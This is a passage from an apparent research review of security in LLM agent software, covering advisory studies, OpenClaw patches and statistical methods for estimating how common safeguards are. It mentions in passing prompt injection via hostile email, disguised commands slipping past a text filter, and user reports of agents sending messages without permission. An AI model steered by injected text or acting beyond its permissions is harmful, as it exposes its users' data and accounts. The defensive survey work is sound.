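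This patch limits authority by refusing to load the file without the operator's permission, rather than searching it for hostile code. The rule was sound, but the developers added the check to only two of the places that load tools. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026), published in May, they had missed a third, which attackers could trigger remotely. Version 4.6.32 fixed it. *CVE-2026-47398*, a record from the security company Rapid7, lists two more unguarded places, which were fixed in version 4.6.40.

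Garware tested several versions with a harmless file. In version 4.6.31, the originally reported route no longer loaded the file, but the third route still did. In 4.6.32, neither route did. Each time, Garware also checked that the program could load the file when the operator allowed it, so that a broken program would not be mistaken for a fixed one. The tests called the loading functions directly and did not attack a complete installation.

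A developer who repeated only the original attack would have wrongly concluded that version 4.6.31 was safe. The vulnerability record also incorrectly listed 4.5.139 as the first fixed version. Garware found that the published package for that version did not contain the check, which first appeared in 4.5.140.

### What the standard categories leave out

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's advisory database for terms related to language models. They found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026, affecting 133 software packages. Of these packages, 84 were mainly for working with models, and they accounted for 226 of the advisories. About 80% of the advisories were listed as resolved, though this does not show whether the fixes worked.

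Advisories usually classify flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software weaknesses. The most common classes were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe loading of stored data (22). The researchers found no new kind of coding error specific to language models.

Two of the researchers then labelled a random sample of 100 advisories affecting packages with a clear or possible connection to language models, using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security organisation. The most common label was supply-chain risks (44 advisories), followed by excessive agency, or giving the model too much power (20), and prompt injection (18). Ten advisories were labelled with both excessive agency and prompt injection.

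If a hostile email made the email assistant run a command, the CWE class might be "command injection". That would correctly describe the faulty code, but it would not show that an email had steered the model or that the assistant had more access than it needed to summarise mail. A developer who relied on the class alone might filter commands and leave the access unchanged. The OWASP label "supply chain" also gives developers little idea of which defence to add, because it covered 44 advisories with 37 different CWE classes.

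The share of vulnerabilities that involve a model varies greatly between studies. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Only 41 (1.4%) clearly needed the model's own action to be exploited, far below the 37.1% share of agent-specific flaws that Shen and colleagues found. The count of 41 leaves out doubtful cases, and the components included libraries that load and run models, where ordinary file-handling bugs are common. The 41 were unusually serious, with 51.2% rated critical.

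Ma and colleagues also had 20 combinations of coding agents and models try to repair vulnerabilities. In their analysis of failures, an average of 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. PALChain's developers faced the same conflict between security and functionality. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.2-Codex.

### Advice and repairs in the OpenClaw community

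OpenClaw is a widely used open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and can control through messaging apps. Malicious skills have appeared in its skill marketplace, but users also report many problems with the agent itself. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related. They kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described concrete concerns.

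These reports received 521 weakness labels, of which 35.3% were for access control, 18.4% for exposure of sensitive data and 16.7% for injection. Some users described agents that sent messages without permission, while others worried about access keys stored in plain text. Only 3.5% of the labels were for weak monitoring, perhaps because people notice a missing log only after something else goes wrong.

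The researchers also found 543 security suggestions in the Reddit comments:

- limiting the agent's access (27%);
- isolating it from the rest of the machine (17%);
- monitoring and auditing (14%);
- checking skills and plugins (12%);
- protecting credentials, requiring human approval, and restricting network access (10% each).

These percentages measure advice rather than adoption, since a person may recommend a container without using one. Some commenters did describe their own practice, such as approving every change the agent makes.

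Maintainers added protections in response to some of the GitHub issues. After one report, they improved logging so that people could trace an injection. After another, they added a screen that shows pending actions and requires explicit approval. In a third case, they separated messaging channels more strictly to stop data passing between them. The study does not report how many issues led to such fixes. GitHub listed 137 of the 180 issues as closed, but a project can close an issue without fixing it.

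The study probably missed some relevant Reddit posts. Two language models screened the posts, and people checked 200 that both had rejected and found none that were relevant. The miss rate could still be about 1.5%, or around 350 posts, which is twice as many as the researchers kept. Akhond and colleagues treat their counts as minimums rather than as estimates of prevalence.

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, examined OpenClaw's patches more closely. Thirteen advisories concerned lists of people allowed to message the agent. The lists accepted names that users could change, so a stranger could message the agent by taking a permitted person's name. In the patches the researchers describe, the maintainers removed matching by name and accepted only permanent account identifiers. This limits who has authority to message the agent, and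 the maintainers don't need to keep a list of suspicious names.

OpenClaw's command filter was harder to repair. It compared the text of a command with rules about what was allowed, but the same command can be written in many ways. Between February 22 and 24, the maintainers patched three ways to disguise a forbidden command. Each patch blocked a known trick, but the filter still relied on the text to determine what a command would do.

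Another patch changed the text that the model reads, which is rare among the repairs in these studies. OpenClaw had presented messages from other agents as if the user had written them, so the maintainers added a label showing that these messages came from another session. The label helps the model distinguish them from the user's messages, but the model may still follow a hostile instruction in them.

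### Why more advisories can mean more scrutiny

Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories for OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit that ended on February 16, and another 150 followed in the next twelve days. The total had reached 602 by May 15, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). OpenClaw had become very popular and many more researchers were examining it, so the eightfold rise since February 16 is unlikely to reflect an equal decline in security.

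A project with hundreds of advisories may be badly built, well examined or both. A project with none may be secure, or nobody may have checked it, or its developers may fix flaws without announcing them. Shen and colleagues counted 221 vulnerabilities in 50 applications, an average of 4.4 each. That count includes only reported flaws, so it doesn't measure how many existed or what share of applications lacked a defence.

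The number of fixes also depends on who looks for flaws. *SoK* (2026), a review of vulnerability research with language models, found that outside maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws that researchers reported to them in bulk. But three software vendors reported shipping many times more fixes after scanning their own code.

Even a published advisory may not be enough to trace how a vulnerability was fixed. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* could not recover the code changes that fixed the vulnerabilities in 130 of OpenClaw's 602 advisories.

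Despite these limits, advisories are useful because they record real faults and, in many cases, the code before and after the repair. They can also reveal failures that a survey of safeguards would miss. For example, OpenClaw's advisories showed that matching permitted senders by name could let strangers in. Before the patches, a survey would have recorded the project's lists of permitted senders as a working safeguard, and its own tests confirmed that matching by name worked as designed.

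## Why the published rates disagree and how to measure them better

The published rates differ mainly because researchers use the same name for different properties and study different collections of software. Approval appears in 92.6% of one sample and 37.2% of another, while estimates of weak authentication range from 6.83% to 91.8%. These figures don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. Detection errors widen some of the gaps, and researchers can correct for these only if they have measured them well.

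### How approval can be both 92.6% and 37.2%

Dai and colleagues found approval or authorization in 137 of the 148 popular agent projects that can run commands. They counted any explicit grant, including a login token that other programs must present to use an application's interface. Majeed and colleagues counted only a step that blocks a tool call until the user answers, and found such an approval gate in 638 of 1,714 hosts.

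The samples also differ. Dai and colleagues required at least 100 stars, while Majeed and colleagues required only 10, and popular projects probably have more people to build safeguards. Nearly a third of the hosts are testing tools or relays, which may have no user to ask. The search for evidence was also narrower for the hosts, because the model that labelled them was given at most 20 files from each.

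Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes to the gap. That depends on the share of the popular projects that pass the narrow rule. If it were 60%, the definition would explain about 33 points of the gap, and the samples and search methods the other 23. If it were 40%, the definition would explain nearly all of it. Both teams have released their data, so a researcher could apply the narrow rule to the popular projects by hand and compare the teams' labels for projects that appear in both collections, probably including Gemini CLI.

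### How weak authentication can be 6.83%, 40.55% or 91.8%

| What the researchers counted | Where they looked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Risky settings in code, corrected for false alarms (Kraishan) | 14,353 servers in the official registry | 6.83% |
| No credentials required (Zhou and colleagues) | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% |
| No OAuth (Padilla) | 414 live servers | 91.8% |

The two surveys of live servers are the easiest to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of servers had no credentials and another 29.00% used static keys instead of OAuth. Padilla's definition counts both groups, so applying it raises their rate to 69.55% and narrows the gap between the surveys from 51 points to 22.

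The choice of servers could account for the whole 22-point gap. Padilla confirmed 640 servers but did not fully test 226 of them, some because they rejected the test program's requests and others because they had gone offline. If all 226 used OAuth, Padilla's rate would fall to 59.4%, and if none did, it would rise to 94.7%. That range includes the larger survey's 69.55%. The surveys also counted servers differently, Zhou and colleagues by combination of internet address and port, and Padilla by web address.

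In one of Padilla's runs, 22.8% of servers allowed tool calls without any credentials, compared with 40.55% in the larger survey. Padilla's servers were less likely to use OAuth but also less likely to be completely open, presumably because more of them used static keys. Someone who compared only the headline figures would wrongly conclude that Padilla's servers were easier for a stranger to use.

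Kraishan's 6.83% is lower partly because the registry includes local servers, which don't need a login. About 36% of the registry's version records list a remote address. If the same share of the scanned servers were remote, and all the exposed servers were remote, about 19% of remote servers would be exposed.

The scan searched for risky settings, so it could also miss servers whose developers never wrote any login code and had no setting to switch off. The 6.83% therefore cannot be used to estimate how many servers lack authentication.

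Kraishan makes a similar point about published vulnerability rates, which may differ as much because of the detectors as because of the servers.

### Correcting a rate for the detector's mistakes

Multiplying the number of projects a detector flags by its precision gives the number of real cases it found, and dividing that by its recall gives the total number of real cases. Expressed as shares of the whole collection:

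true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 applications have an approval gate. The strict detector flags 25% of the applications, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 66.7%. The looser one flags 40%, with a precision of 70% and a recall of 93.3%. Their uncorrected rates are 15 points apart, but the formula gives 30% for both.

Kraishan corrected the 6.83% estimate for precision but not for recall, which nobody has measured reliably for this weakness. A recall of 80% would raise the estimate to 8.5%, and a recall of 50% to 13.7%. The scan would have to miss about five of every six cases for detector error alone to raise the estimate to 40.55%.

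Recall is hard to measure directly, because it requires a set of real cases that the detector did not help to find. A researcher can instead take one random sample of flagged projects and another of unflagged ones, label both by hand, and add the results:

true share = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × miss rate

Here the miss rate is the share of unflagged projects that have the property. The strict detector leaves 750 applications unflagged, 100 of which have a gate, so its miss rate is 13.3%. The flagged applications contribute 20 percentage points and the unflagged ones 10, for a total of 30% again.

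When a practice is rare, researchers need to check a large sample of the projects the detector did not flag. If they check 100 and find no missed cases, up to 3.7% of unflagged projects could still be missed cases. If the detector flags few projects, that could add about 3.5 percentage points to the estimate, which is a lot for a practice that only 5% of projects have. Checking 1,000 without finding a miss would reduce the possible addition to less than half a point.

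Both formulas work only if the labelled sample resembles the population, so the sample should include difficult cases and should not be drawn from the projects used to tune the detector. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, a paper on medical tests, states the general condition that the accuracy estimates must be unbiased for the particular application.

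### Why detectors overcount rare practices

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They describe the test by its sensitivity and specificity. For a safety practice, sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of projects with the practice that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of projects without the practice that the detector does not flag.

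Suppose 500 of 10,000 projects (5%) screen incoming text for injected instructions, and a survey uses a detector with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity to find them. The detector correctly flags 475 of the 500 and wrongly flags 190 (2%) of the other 9,500. The measured rate is therefore 6.65% (665 projects), and 29% of the flagged projects don't have the practice.

The detector is fairly accurate, but projects without the practice outnumber the others by 19 to one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. The same detector gives very different results when the practice is more common:

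| True share of projects | Share the detector flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.93% | 68% |
| 5% | 6.65% | 29% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 8% |
| 40% | 39.2% | 3% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 0.2% |

This detector overcounts practices that fewer than about 29% of projects have and undercounts more common ones. Surveys that don't correct for this can therefore make the difference between common and rare safeguards look smaller than it is.

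Precision is 100% minus the last column, so it depends on how common the practice is. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula. A researcher who measures a precision of 71% in one collection cannot safely reuse it in another. If only 1% of projects in the new collection have the practice, the detector flags 2.93% of them all, and correcting that figure with the old precision gives 2.2%, more than twice the true share.

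Sensitivity and specificity don't automatically change with prevalence, so epidemiologists use them to make the correction. The reported share consists of correct flags and false ones:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in the same way:

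true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the injection screen, the formula gives (0.0665 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0465 ÷ 0.93, which is exactly 5%. It also gives the correct 1% for the other collection.

The estimator fails if a detector flags projects with and without the practice equally often, because the denominator is zero and the reported share contains no information about the true one. The estimate can also be negative. If the detector above flagged only 1.5% of a sample, fewer than its expected false alarms, the formula would give about −0.5%. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative results with zero.

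For rare practices, a small error in the specificity can greatly change the corrected share. Suppose the researchers estimated the 98% from 100 projects without the practice, two of which the detector wrongly flagged. The true false-alarm rate could then be from 0.6% to 7%, and the corrected share from zero to about 6.5%. Many validation samples in this field are about that size or smaller. Majeed and colleagues, for example, checked their final labels on 30 hosts. A sample that small matters less for the approval gates they were counting, which are fairly common, than it would for a rarer practice such as an injection filter.

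With 2,000 such projects and 40 false alarms, the corrected share would still range from about 4.3% to 5.5%, even if the detector's sensitivity were known exactly. But a researcher who labeled 2,000 projects by hand could estimate the rate without a detector.

### How many projects people need to read

A direct estimate of a rare practice takes fewer projects than one might expect. For a simple random sample and the usual 95% confidence level, the number is approximately:

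sample size = 1.96² × true share × (1 − true share) ÷ margin²

For a true share of 5% and a margin of error of two percentage points, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0004, or about 456 projects. About 23 of them would have the practice. The Wilson interval, which Kraishan uses because it works better for rare properties, would run from 3.4% to 7.5%.

Population size makes little difference. A random sample from the 6,994 candidates that Majeed and colleagues collected would need about 428 projects instead of 456. The margin of error matters much more, since halving it to one point would require about 1,825 projects. More common practices also need larger samples for the same margin. For a practice found in 37.2% of projects, a two-point margin requires about 2,240 projects. A five-point margin is probably adequate for a practice that common, and it requires only 359.

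Majeed and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to set their sample size at 68 candidates, with a confidence level of 90% and a margin of error of ten percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to estimate roughly what share of the candidates are real hosts. But it would be far too small to study a practice with 5% adoption, because only three or four of the 68 projects would be likely to have it.

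The work is manageable. If two people each spent half an hour on every project, 456 projects would take 456 hours in total, or about eleven weeks of full-time work for one person. Finding the projects would take longer, because only 21 of the 68 candidates were real hosts. At that rate, researchers would have to screen almost 1,500 candidates to find 456.

The two-point margin accounts only for random sampling error, not for labelling mistakes or projects missing from the sampling frame. With only about 23 positive cases, a survey of this size also could not reliably compare coding agents with personal assistants.

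### What a better survey would look like

Researchers should first state exactly which software the rate describes. The population could be, for example, host applications on GitHub that have at least ten stars, had a code change in the past year and let a model call tools that change something. These limits have to suit the software being studied. A ten-star minimum would exclude more than half of the servers Kraishan scanned, because the median server had one star.

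Repositories found by keyword search still need to be checked. Kraishan cites work by Kalliamvakou and colleagues on the pitfalls of mining GitHub, and data on agent software has similar problems. Majeed and colleagues examined an existing dataset of 2,297 MCP repositories and found that its creators had labelled Gemini CLI as both a client and a server, though it is only a client. The official Python library for MCP, which is neither, had the same label, as did an IBM repository that mainly lists the company's servers. Using those labels unchecked would have added documentation and libraries to the denominator of an approval rate, counting them as applications without an approval gate.

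Researchers should then remove duplicates and abandoned projects, and report how many they removed at each step. Across four runs, Padilla recorded 972 sightings of 640 servers, so about a third were repeats. Abandonment is harder to judge, because a small, finished tool may need no updates. A project with no recent changes but many current downloads should probably stay in the sample. One prolific developer can also distort the results. One server in the registry had published 1,159 versions, so Kraishan recalculated one of the rates with a cap on how much each server could contribute, and it barely changed.

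The survey should report each rate as a share of users as well as a share of applications. Imagine 1,000 applications, ten of which have 90% of the users. If those ten and 40 others have an approval gate, only 5% of applications have one, but about 90% of users have an application with one. The first figure helps someone choosing an unfamiliar project from a list, and the second helps someone estimating how many people have protection. A random sample of 456 from 7,000 projects would have only about a 6.5% chance of including any particular heavily used project. Researchers should therefore read all of the most-used projects, sample the rest at random, and weight the two groups accordingly. Download counts are an imperfect measure of use because automated systems also download software, but they are a better measure than stars.

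Two people should label every sampled project without seeing each other's answers or the detector's. This matters most for rare practices, because reviewers who wrongly credit 2% of projects would inflate a 5% rate just as a detector with the same error would. The survey should report agreement separately for each practice, and show the rate both when doubtful cases count as "yes" and when they count as "no". Mixing the practices during labelling also helps. Kraishan shuffled the findings so that a long run of similar cases would not change the labeller's standards.

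If a detector labels the rest of the collection, the human reviewers also need to check a large random sample of the projects it did not flag. They should sample whole projects rather than single files. Kraishan's check of 120 unflagged files is difficult to convert into a rate for servers because each server has many files.

Researchers should install and run a random subsample to learn whether the safeguards are on by default. Suppose 37.2% of hosts have an approval gate in their code, and 35 of 50 randomly chosen hosts with a gate start with it switched on. Then about 26% of all hosts would have the gate on by default. They could also run attack tests on each host with the gate on and off. For remote servers, researchers would need to test running services, preferably with the operators' permission.

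The survey should also be repeated, because this software changes quickly. Among registry server entries that changed at all, the median first change came within a day of publication. Each snapshot therefore has to record the exact version of the code, as Dai and colleagues did.

Each survey round should include both the earlier projects and a new random sample. Suppose 5% of 1,000 projects have an injection filter, and a year later 8% of them do. If 2,000 new projects have appeared and only 2% of them have a filter, the overall rate has fallen to 4%. A survey with only new samples would show this decline but miss the improvement among the original projects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 8% between two separate random samples, a survey would need a little over 1,000 projects in each.

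The detector also needs a new accuracy check in every round. *From case counts to probability sampling* notes that the Rogan-Gladen estimator depends on constant test characteristics. A detector built on a language model can change when the provider updates the model. Even an unchanged detector can become less accurate if developers start building approval gates in ways it does not recognise.

### What surveys of public documents can show

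Some surveys rely on what developers publish about their products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent agents as they were on December 31, 2025. The researchers used documentation, websites, papers and correspondence with the developers, but did not test how the agents behaved.

Surveys like this can cover products whose code is private. Of the 30 agents, 23 are fully closed. The other seven, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Browser Use, have an open-source framework or surrounding program. The documents can also describe when a safeguard applies, which a yes-or-no label leaves out. Three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, while four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

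According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, seven of the 30 agents have documented defences against prompt injection, eight limit what their tools may do, and nine have documented sandboxing or similar isolation. The sandboxing rate is therefore 30%, compared with about 70% in the popular open-source projects. A company may use a sandbox without describing it publicly, so the gap does not show that commercial agents are sandboxed less often.

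Staufer and colleagues handle this problem by marking a confirmed absence as "None" and a lack of public information as "None found". Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 (56%) are "None found". If all the undocumented agents had injection defences, the true share would be 100% instead of 23%. The survey is good evidence that buyers and regulators cannot learn much from public documents, but it does not show where between those two figures the true share lies. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

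Documents can also make products look safer than they are. As a partial check, Staufer and colleagues recorded known security incidents and found documented prompt injection vulnerabilities in two of the five browser agents.

The 30 agents were selected as important products, so their percentages do not describe agents in general. Language models with web search suggested 95 candidates, and the researchers chose agents that were publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. Each also had to show significant public interest or come from a major developer. An open-source project could meet the public-interest requirement with 20,000 stars, whereas the minimum for the 157 popular projects was 100. The researchers also excluded tools used only for coding, although coding agents make up almost half of those 157.

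At least three open-source agents in the index are also among the 157 projects, so researchers could test how well documents reflect code by comparing what the developers document with what reviewers found in the repository. Three agents are too few to estimate a rate, but the same comparison across a few dozen open-source projects would show how often "None found" means that a safeguard is missing.
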